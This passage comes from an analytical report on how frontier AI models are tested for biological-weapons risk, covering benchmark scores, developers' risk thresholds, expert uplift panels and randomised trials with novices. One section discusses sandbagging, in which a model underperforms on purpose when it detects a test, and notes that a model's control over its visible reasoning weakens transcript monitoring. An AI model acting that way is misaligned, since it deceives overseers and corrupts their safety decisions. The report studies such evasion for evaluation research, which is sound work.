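Other explanations have more to do with the questions than the experts. Virologists specialise narrowly, so one who has spent years on a technique may write a question that a colleague can't answer. Someone troubleshooting a real experiment would also ask for more information or run another test, which takes longer than half an hour. In some cases the specialists may disagree about the answer. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, whose review of safety tests appears below, note that the questions are so specialised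 that they approach the limits of expert consensus.

Model scores help to show how much of the experts' low score is due to disagreement over the answers. If most of the answers reflected one writer's opinion, a model could rarely match them exactly. But the best reported model score is now 57.4%, and leaks are an unlikely explanation because the answers aren't public. Someone other than the writer must therefore be able to reach more than half of the answers. The experts' low score mostly shows that the questions are hard and the marking is strict.

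The model does better than the experts on this task, but all-or-nothing scoring makes its lead, 57.4% to 22.1%, look larger than it is. On the same assumption of six independent statements, the model would be right about 91% of them and the experts about 78%. The comparison is also between a system trained on most of the literature and people with half an hour to search it, and it doesn't measure how well either would do in the laboratory.

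### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

In June 2025, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, examined what eight developers had published about their biological safety tests. They found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any, and Meta gave hardly any detail. For the other three, they counted how many of the tests were benchmarks, meaning closed questions with automatic grading:

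| Developer | Model | Benchmarks among its biological tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 5 (80%) |

The percentages are based on very few tests, and they don't show which developers were more careful. Anthropic ran as many benchmarks as Google DeepMind but more tests of other kinds. The benchmarks came with sample questions, but the developers rarely published the grading criteria for the other tests or explained what a given result meant, so outsiders could learn little from those tests.

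WMDP and LAB-Bench were already largely saturated, but the VCT was not. Ho and Berg point out that the best score at the time was o3's 43.8%, which left plenty of room to distinguish between models. Anthropic had described the VCT as saturated because Claude Opus 4 had passed the expert baseline.

They consider the VCT substantially more informative than the other two. It targets practical knowledge relevant to working with animal viruses, while they find WMDP similar to a science quiz and LAB-Bench covers biology in general. They also doubt that planted errors resemble real ones. Someone following a protocol usually has the correct version and makes mistakes carrying it out, so they don't need help spotting an altered temperature. This seems right, although a model that understands why a step requires a certain temperature could probably help with real mistakes too.

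They found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but also no good reason to rule it out. They therefore largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to add stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

### Scores since the review

VCT scores have kept rising:

| Test-taker | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% |
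| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 57.4% |

The two Claude scores come from *RSP Evaluations*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and reports that the model outscored every expert who had taken the test. In 2025, the leading model outscored 94% of them.

SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, but that range is too narrow to include the sampling error from using only 322 questions, which gives a 95% margin of about ±5.5 points. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview is about that size, so it could be due to chance, and different evaluators ran the two tests. The gap between either model and the experts is far too large to be due to chance.

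Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study published in August, and found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that they considered relevant to real risks.

Item response theory shows why easy questions stop being useful. In the two-parameter model, the information that one item gives about a test-taker's ability is

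I = a²P(1 − P)

where a is the item's discrimination and P the probability of a correct answer. At P = 0.5 this is 0.25a², and at P = 0.98 it is only about 0.02a², so it takes some 13 questions of the easier kind to learn as much as from one of the harder kind. An average over all the questions can therefore look flat while models improve quickly on the few that still matter. A developer who watched only WMDP would have missed most of the progress since 2025.

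Anthropic still used the VCT in June 2026 to assess Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. But according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, so its assessment now focuses on help for experts.

### What the tests leave out

| Test | Nearest construct | What a high score leaves open |
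|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Recognising specialist facts connected with weapons | Whether the model can recall the facts and combine them |
| LAB-Bench | Handling the papers, data and DNA sequences of ordinary research | Whether it can find faults that nobody planted, or help with dangerous viruses in particular |
| VCT | Diagnosing a virology problem from an expert's description | Whether it can help someone who can't describe the problem |

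None of the three tests measures physical skill. A model can explain how to keep a cell culture sterile, but a person has to do it and may contaminate the sample without noticing. The tests also don't cover access to a laboratory, which is expensive to equip and hard to acquire discreetly. Ho and Berg mention the counterargument that many people already work in such laboratories. This is true, but most of them are not the novices the tests are supposed to be about.

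The tests also consist of separate questions, while laboratory work is a long sequence in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Small mistakes can ruin the result unless someone notices and corrects them.

Averaging scores across separate questions can also understate the risk. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, describe a model that fails 75% of the questions but correctly answers the other 25%, which together explain one dangerous task. Its average score would look reassuring even though the model could do real harm. They propose grouping questions by the task they serve, separating the needs of unskilled and highly skilled attackers, and including non-biological steps.

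One alternative is to have the model write out a whole procedure. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a model write instructions for common laboratory procedures and used software to grade them. The instructions were relevant, but the researchers had not yet established how accurate the grader was.

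For novices, the most important skill these tests leave out is probably working out what to ask. Experts wrote the VCT and LAB-Bench questions in technical language and included the details needed for an answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) suggest this as one reason why benchmarks may overstate a model's usefulness to beginners. Their laboratory trial found no significant rise in the number of novices completing the main tasks. A novice may not know what to ask next. For example, someone who doesn't know what healthy cells look like won't think to photograph unhealthy ones. A novice may also fail to recognise a wrong answer.

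### Unwritten knowledge is not all manual

The VCT tests many judgments that laboratories seldom write down but an experienced colleague can explain when asked, such as which of several possible faults to check first, or whether an odd result matters. A model that does well on it can supply some of what a novice would otherwise have to get from a supervisor. Critics of tests of hazardous knowledge often argue that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which no written exam can measure. Ho and Berg accept this for what they call somatic tacit knowledge, which people acquire with their hands. But tacit knowledge also includes judgments like those in the VCT.

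A high VCT score should therefore raise anyone's estimate of the risk, unless they believe manual skill is the only obstacle that matters. Ho and Berg observe that virologists who discuss the subject consider manual skill important but don't rank it above the other obstacles.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by exaggerating the importance of tacit knowledge, because models can put into words most of what a technical project needs. One of their main examples is a terrorist who carried out complex chemical work. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes do difficult technical work, but it involved chemistry rather than biology, and one success can't show how many others tried and failed. Brent and McKelvey also consider current benchmarks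 inadequate and, like Ackerman and colleagues, want tests that follow the tasks of a whole project to show where a model can no longer help.

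## Risk thresholds: what a test score can and cannot settle

Developers use tests like the VCT to help decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards under a safety policy or a regulation. These thresholds are defined by what people could do with a model's help, but the tests measure how well the model answers questions or completes set tasks. Developers therefore have to argue from one to the other, and in biology it has become hard to argue either that a model has reached a threshold or that it hasn't.

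### How developers word the thresholds

Anthropic sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

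Neither definition includes a score, and careful readers could disagree about what "significantly" means or who has a basic technical background. The definitions also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on an updated threshold for novel weapons.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets similar thresholds. Its High threshold concerns help for novices with known biological or chemical threats, and its Critical threshold includes helping experts create highly dangerous new ones. An internal safety group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, has a threshold for models that would help people with low to medium resources enough to cause severe additional harm.

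Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the Code, they define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Developers choose the tiers themselves and make the first judgement about where a model falls. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has tiers that correspond to CB-1 and CB-2.

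### Ruling a model out and ruling it in

A rule-out argument uses evidence to show that a model is below a threshold. Starting from a low score on a virology test, it needs these premises:

1. Nobody named in the threshold could cause the harm through the model unless the model had the tested ability.
2. A model with that ability would score above a certain mark.
3. The evaluators brought out the best performance that a capable attacker could.
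4. The model scored below the mark.

If all four hold, the model is below the threshold. The argument doesn't require the test to resemble weapons work, so even a basic knowledge quiz can be enough.

A rule-in argument tries to show that a model is above a threshold. Starting from a high score, it needs more:

1. The score reflects an ability that carries over to real problems, rather than leaked answers or cues in the options.
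2. The people named in the threshold lack that ability.
3. They could get the help they need out of the model and act on it, including the laboratory work.
4. The help would make enough difference to count as significant.

The VCT provides good evidence for the first of these and some for the second, because novices with web access could hardly answer its questions. It provides almost no evidence about the other two.

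The two arguments are very unequal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that a model is above the threshold. A model above it would pass the test 99% of the time, but the test is old, and a model below it would also pass 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.80, which raises the probability from 40% to only 45%. A fail multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.20, which lowers the probability to about 3%. A fail would therefore be very reassuring, but once models start passing the test, it provides almost no information.

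### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the lower threshold

Anthropic sets a mark for each of its automated tests and calls a result "notable" if it reaches the mark:

| Test | Threshold | Mark | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | CB-1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | CB-1 | above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | CB-1 | all criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
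| RNA prediction and design | CB-2 | above the 75th percentile of human participants; above the best participant | passed the first mark |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | better than a standard protein model | passed |

The model passed three of the four marks for CB-1, and its VCT score was more than twice the mark. Yet Anthropic concludes only that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold", and that caution is correct. A model passes the VCT mark by doing better than the average virologist at picking out the true statements in a list, which Claude Opus 4 already did in 2025. A pass can't show that someone with a science degree could turn the model's answers into a weapon.

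The long-form tasks are closer to what the threshold describes because they test the design of a multi-step process from start to finish. But the result on the first task was 0.81, only 0.01 above the mark. If the mark had been 0.82, only the second task's result would have passed it, and Anthropic doesn't explain in the card why it considers help significant at 0.80.

Small differences in VCT scores can also come from the software that runs the test. Anthropic had recently updated it to support the thinking and effort settings of newer models:

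| Model | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Opus 5 was three points ahead under the old software and four points behind under the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful for CB-1, and with a mark at 0.221 they clearly aren't. But with a mark at 0.57, each model would have passed under one version of the software and failed under the other.

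The test of evading DNA screening is meant to measure whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order and still work biologically. It has a more basic problem, and Anthropic plans to drop it, because the scores may not reflect whether the designs would work. The automatic grader can reject valid approaches and accept useless ones. Mythos 5.1's low score is therefore not reassuring, and Anthropic doesn't use it to argue that the model is safe.

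The CB-1 verdict had little practical effect because Anthropic had already treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities. It gave Mythos 5.1 the matching protections, including real-time classifiers that check conversations and security against theft of the model. Anthropic considers the remaining risk low but not negligible. Its policy allows it to spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards for that threshold are in place. This is a sensible use of effort, but it may mean that nobody ever establishes when the threshold was crossed.

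### The higher threshold

Anthropic concluded more firmly that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold. This conclusion can't be based on the two automated tests, because the model did well on both. In the RNA task, it had to predict how well unfamiliar sequences would perform and then design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in the field, and Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of this group on prediction. Anthropic calls such tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators, so doing well on them doesn't settle whether a model crosses the threshold, although a failure would have been evidence that it doesn't.

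The decision therefore depended on expert judgement. Biologists and chemists worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its uplift, or how much it improved what they could achieve, from 0 to 4. A 3 meant the model was like a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

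Anthropic lists four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying. The model rarely had ideas that reviewers thought new. It built on a user's framing instead of challenging it, and it reassured people about obstacles until they pushed back. It sometimes misreported what published papers had found. In its laboratory plans, it presented guesses as confident estimates and sometimes ignored limits on space or staff. Users with relevant expertise were more likely to catch these errors. That supports Anthropic's conclusion, because a team without a specialist would be less likely to notice them.

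Another exercise points partly the other way. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. The specialist pairs scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in plant disease.

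This result is some evidence against the claim that the model can't replace scarce experts, but it doesn't refute it. With only five teams, one unusually good generalist could account for much of the result. The specialists may not have been among the few world-leading experts that CB-2 concerns. The exercise also ended with a written plan, so it didn't test whether the plan's errors would matter in practice. But if a future model passed every automated test and generalists using it consistently matched specialists, the case for ruling out CB-2 would depend almost entirely on experts' impressions of the model's creativity and judgement.

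In the end, Anthropic kept the CB-1 label for Mythos 5.1 but gave the model wider restrictions on dual-use biology than weaker models have. It did the same for Claude Opus 5.5, whose system card it published three weeks later.

### What outside reviewers made of the decision

MCNAIR's review agreed that Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to cross CB-2, but criticised the evidence in several ways. The expert panels may have had fewer than ten members in total, and only three rated the model's help with chemistry. If two of them gave it a 3 and the third gave it a 0, the average was 2. Replacing the third expert with one who also gave it a 3 would have raised the average to 3. A larger panel would be an easy improvement.

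MCNAIR also suspected that the RNA test didn't bring out the model's best work. The human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a million tokens, worth about $50 at the price for Fable 5.1. MCNAIR estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic's results make this a reasonable concern. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when the company gave it eight reports from another model's earlier attempts, along with two million tokens and more time. The reports may explain much of that gain, but the standard test evidently didn't measure the most the model could do.

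The most serious objection is that independent review is limited. METR (2026) reviewed Mythos 5.1 before its release, but only for its ability to do AI research and development. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off. For biology, outside experts took part in the tests and outside companies graded some of the tests, but Anthropic did not report that anyone independent had checked its conclusion. MCNAIR suggests giving an outside assessor all the private evidence and letting it publish its own view. SecureBio has done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

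The system card for Mythos 5.2, from November, left the same questions open. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from another 16-hour exercise, with one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second considered the task impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far had received more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

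These numbers have no clear connection to the threshold. No group did the task unaided, so both the participants and the graders were guessing how the participants would have done without help. Even if the estimate of 15 days is accurate, nobody has said whether 30 days would amount to replacing a scarce expert. Mowshowitz accepts the decision that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but wants to know what higher number would have crossed it. He describes the marginal decisions as based on "vibes" and doubts that the method would catch a real change in advance.

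This criticism is stronger for CB-2 than for CB-1. Anthropic published marks for the automated tests but no equivalent for the expert ratings or team exercises, which matter most to the decision. For example, it could have stated beforehand that it would treat CB-2 as crossed if several experts rated a model 4, or if generalist teams matched specialists in two exercises in a row. Such a rule might be wrong, but critics could argue about it instead of guessing what it is.

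### OpenAI's newer tests

OpenAI is trying to turn some of these judgements into tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three that are labelled exploratory in the card. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about a biological experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the results support it. In EUREKA-Bench, the model devises a new method for a prediction problem in biology, and the method is scored separately for accuracy and novelty. The third test, from Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own, using harmless organisms.

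EUREKA-Bench targets one of the weaknesses that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1, a lack of new ideas. It scores accuracy separately from novelty, so a strange but useless method can't pass as creative. But a person or model still has to judge what is new, and that remains difficult.

Bio-Probe uses unpublished results from seven academics, which protects it from contamination, but it has only 21 of them. If each prediction were scored as right or wrong, a model with 50% accuracy would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. Probability estimates contain more information, but a set this small can only reveal large differences between models. It would be a poor basis for a threshold decision by itself, and the label "exploratory" suggests that OpenAI isn't using it as one.

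### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. The company hoped that a model clearly passing a threshold would also persuade other developers and governments to act.

The first important decision came in 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people enough to require the third level of safeguards, ASL-3. It applied those safeguards as a precaution. That July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

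Anthropic (2026) gave this problem as one reason for rewriting its policy in February. It describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which models pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the results don't make a strong case that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

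The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now also publishes a risk report every three to six months on its models' abilities and its safeguards, and some of these reports will require outside review. Many of Anthropic's goals for future safeguards are public but not binding. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, notes that the policy puts less emphasis on ruling models in or out and more on overall risk.

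Anthropic's account of the evidence is convincing, and it fits the earlier example in which a pass raised the probability from 40% to 45%. But ambiguous tests don't by themselves justify weaker commitments. Even when every result is unclear, a policy can require safeguards whenever a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability, which is how Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's other reasons matter more here. It had found the ASL-3 safeguards affordable but thought one company might be unable to achieve those for higher levels. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is not currently possible. If a company can't meet a requirement and a test result is uncertain, the company will be under strong pressure to decide that the requirement doesn't apply. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels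 so that compliance was easy, but this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

### Why a low score is reassuring only after a real effort

In a rule-out argument, the premise about elicitation fails most often. In the earlier example, a fail lowered the probability of danger from 40% to 3%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the evaluators failed to bring out the model's ability, in which case any model fails the test. A dangerous model would fail 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 21% of the time, and a harmless one 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36% of the time. A fail would then lower the probability of danger only to 28%. Doubt about elicitation can make a low score much weaker evidence of safety, but it doesn't weaken the evidence of danger from a high score.

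Refusals are the easiest cause of low scores to notice. Developers try to avoid them by testing "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the usual training to refuse. Anthropic took several of its CB-1 scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier helpful-only version, which still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks.

A special version may also be less capable than the released one. Anthropic suspects that the poor judgement its experts saw was somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only version, so the weaknesses that ruled out CB-2 could be milder in the released model. Anthropic found similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion, but with modestly less confidence.

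Weak prompting is harder to detect. A model may need search tools, better instructions, more time or several attempts, and an evaluator who doesn't try these can mistake a poor set-up for a lack of ability. How much the evaluator should try depends on who might misuse the model. People who reach a commercial model through its website can rewrite their prompts but can't retrain it. Anyone who downloads an open model can also fine-tune it, so the evaluator should try that too. One useful check is to plot the score against the amount of computing the model may use. If the score is still rising at the largest amount tested, the evaluator hasn't found the model's limit.

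A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do so if it detects that it is being tested and predicts that a high score would lead to restrictions. Anthropic had another model rate 500 randomly chosen transcripts from the CB-1 tests for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10.

Finding no cases in 500 transcripts means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.6% of transcripts contain sandbagging the grader would notice, a rate that could hardly change a score. Sandbagging the grader wouldn't notice is the greater worry. Anthropic reports in the same card that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so checking transcripts is less reassuring. Sandbagging is unlikely to explain the CB-1 results, since the model scored above most of the marks. It matters more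 for CB-2, where the conclusion depends on what the model failed to do.

### False alarms and missed dangers

An evaluator can make two mistakes about a threshold. One is to treat a harmless model as dangerous, and the other is to treat a dangerous model as harmless. Let C be the cost of unnecessary safeguards and L the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model without them. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, stronger safeguards are worthwhile when

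p > C/(C + L)

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are justified once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A developer whose test results are ambiguous should therefore usually add safeguards, even though it couldn't convince a sceptic that the model is dangerous.

The same formula explains why ambiguity becomes a bigger problem at higher levels. Suppose the next set of safeguards costs ten times as much, perhaps because it means withholding the model altogether, while L stays the same. The required probability rises to 10/30, or 33%. A 10% chance of danger would then justify content filters but not a halt to the release. (Nobody knows L, of course, and estimates of the harm from a biological attack differ enormously.)

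False alarms in biology hinder legitimate researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Anthropic changed the safeguards to block biology requests about 85% less often, aiming to stop blocking harmless ones. Such a large cut suggests that most of the earlier blocks had done little to prevent misuse.

Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company considers the precaution necessary because Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

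Giving different people different access reduces the losses caused by caution. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in biomedical research to apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. If the vetting works, C falls without much increase in risk, and the developer can justify acting on weaker evidence. But vetting is likely to favour large, established institutions over a student or a small laboratory in a poorer country, so some of the losses remain.

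### Warning levels

A single threshold gives a developer no time to prepare, so a developer can also set a warning level below it. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework does this with "alert thresholds" on early-warning tests, which should flag a model that might reach the real threshold before the next round of testing. An alert leads to a closer assessment, and perhaps to preparing safeguards, but does not mean that the model is already dangerous.

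A cheap test that can rule a model out as dangerous makes a good first filter, because only models that score above its cutoff need slow and expensive studies. The cutoff should be low enough that a dangerous model almost never scores below it, even if many harmless models then trigger alerts. A VCT cutoff of 0.221 could have worked well in early 2025. By September 2026, every leading model scored far above it, so it could no longer show which of them needed further study.

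The main difficulty is timing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten weeks apart. At that pace, if a follow-up study takes six months, the warning level has to be low enough for a model to reach it two or three releases before the dangerous one. Setting that level requires forecasting how fast scores will rise, and a warning that comes too early is easy to ignore.

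Anthropic's wider restrictions on Mythos 5 and its successors go beyond what it requires for CB-1, although the company says CB-2 has not been reached. The restrictions amount to an unofficial intermediate level. If Anthropic made that level official and stated what triggers it, customers and critics would know what to expect. More levels would not resolve the underlying uncertainty, however, because each would need its own argument connecting scores to real help, and a developer can be as unsure whether a model has crossed a warning level as whether it has crossed the threshold itself.

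### Reporting standards

Outsiders can judge these arguments only if developers publish enough about them. STREAM (ChemBio), the reporting standard cited earlier on human baselines, also calls for developers to explain which threat each test concerns, how they graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how they interpreted the results. These items correspond closely to the premises of the rule-out and rule-in arguments, so when a developer omits one, outsiders usually cannot check the matching premise.

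The Mythos 5.1 card does well on several of these points. Anthropic states its marks, identifies which results come from a helpful-only version, and reports a software change that made its rankings look unstable. The card gives less information about the size of the expert panels, and it doesn't explain what would have changed Anthropic's conclusion on CB-2.

Developers can't publish everything, because detailed biology questions or transcripts could help an attacker or contaminate future tests. But they can safely publish most of the missing information, including the number of experts, the spread of their ratings, the computing budget and the result that would trigger a threshold. Committing to that trigger before testing would be the most valuable addition, because a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to read an ambiguous result in its favor. An outside reviewer with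 full access could report whether the evidence that has to stay private supports the developer's conclusion.

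## From test scores to practical help: controlled trials in biology

The most direct way to find out how much a model helps people is to give it to some of them, withhold it from others, and compare the results. Two studies published in February 2026 did this for biology. In one, beginners with models got far more answers right on computer-based tasks than beginners without them. The other tested beginners in a laboratory, where models made no clear difference to how many finished the work.

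### What a trial adds to a benchmark

Uplift is how much more often people succeed at a task with the model than without it. A benchmark doesn't measure either success rate, because it tests the model without a user. A model could score 100% on questions that anyone can answer with a minute of searching and still provide no uplift.

A randomised trial assigns access to a model at random, which makes access an intervention in Pearl's sense. The groups with and without the model then differ in other ways only by chance. If evaluators instead compared people who already use models with people who don't, the users might do better because they were keener or knew more to begin with.

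If the success rate is p₁ with the model and p₀ without it, researchers may report the difference p₁ − p₀, the risk ratio p₁/p₀, or the odds ratio

[p₁/(1 − p₁)]/[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

If a model raises the success rate from 20% to 50%, the difference is 30 percentage points and the risk ratio is 2.5, but the odds ratio is 4, because the odds rise from 0.25 to 1. An odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the matching risk ratio, and readers often mistake one for the other.

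### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

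The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group and stopped both groups from asking other people for help online.

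The participants had five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus in the cells, which together model the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

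| Outcome | With models | Internet alone | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome, and models did not improve it. The best evidence of a benefit came from cell culture. The model group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and its higher success rate just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The difference in success rates was significant among participants who attended regularly (P = 0.025), but this was one of several comparisons, and excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance that randomization created.

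The model group also got further in tasks it didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the control group completed the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, reports 16 of 17 steps. Both counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because participants had to pass each step to reach the next, so an early lead carries over to later steps. In a statistical model that allows for this, the probability of a positive effect was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

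Finally, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The estimate suggests a modest benefit on single tasks but does not cover the workflow as a whole.

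### What four completions against five can show

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks, or about 14 people and 31 people. With about 75 people in each group, the trial had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large, but only nine people finished in total.

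With five completions in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for a significant difference at the 5% level. If models had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, the expected result would have been ten completions against five, which would not have been significant. The researchers calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

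The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. "No significant difference" here means that the data were too imprecise to show whether models helped or hindered, which is a much weaker result than a finding of no effect. (The interval for the pooled estimate has the same upper end by coincidence, but it measures something different.)

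The trial is more informative about the absolute success rate. With 4 successes among 77 participants, a standard 95% interval is about 2% to 13%. It is therefore unlikely that a quarter of such novices could have completed the workflow in eight weeks with models of that generation, whatever the models' effect on the ratio.

A repeat of the trial would have to be much larger to detect a doubling. With the same kind of test and an 80% chance of success, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

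n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)]/(p₁ − p₀)²

For rates of 6.6% and 13.2%, that gives about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as Active Site had. Measuring an outcome that more people reach would also help. The workflow result depended heavily on the hardest tasks. Only 12 people in the model group completed the DNA task, so no more than 12 could have completed all three tasks, however much the models helped with the cells.

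### Answering questions with a model's help

The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, which supplied the earlier figure for novices on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), covered eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on the written questions for two months, sometimes using models and sometimes only the web. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience typically did one long task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

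Overall, novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The paper describes them as "4.16× more accurate", which confuses odds with accuracy. Their accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%.

| Task set | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
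| A coding task about DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

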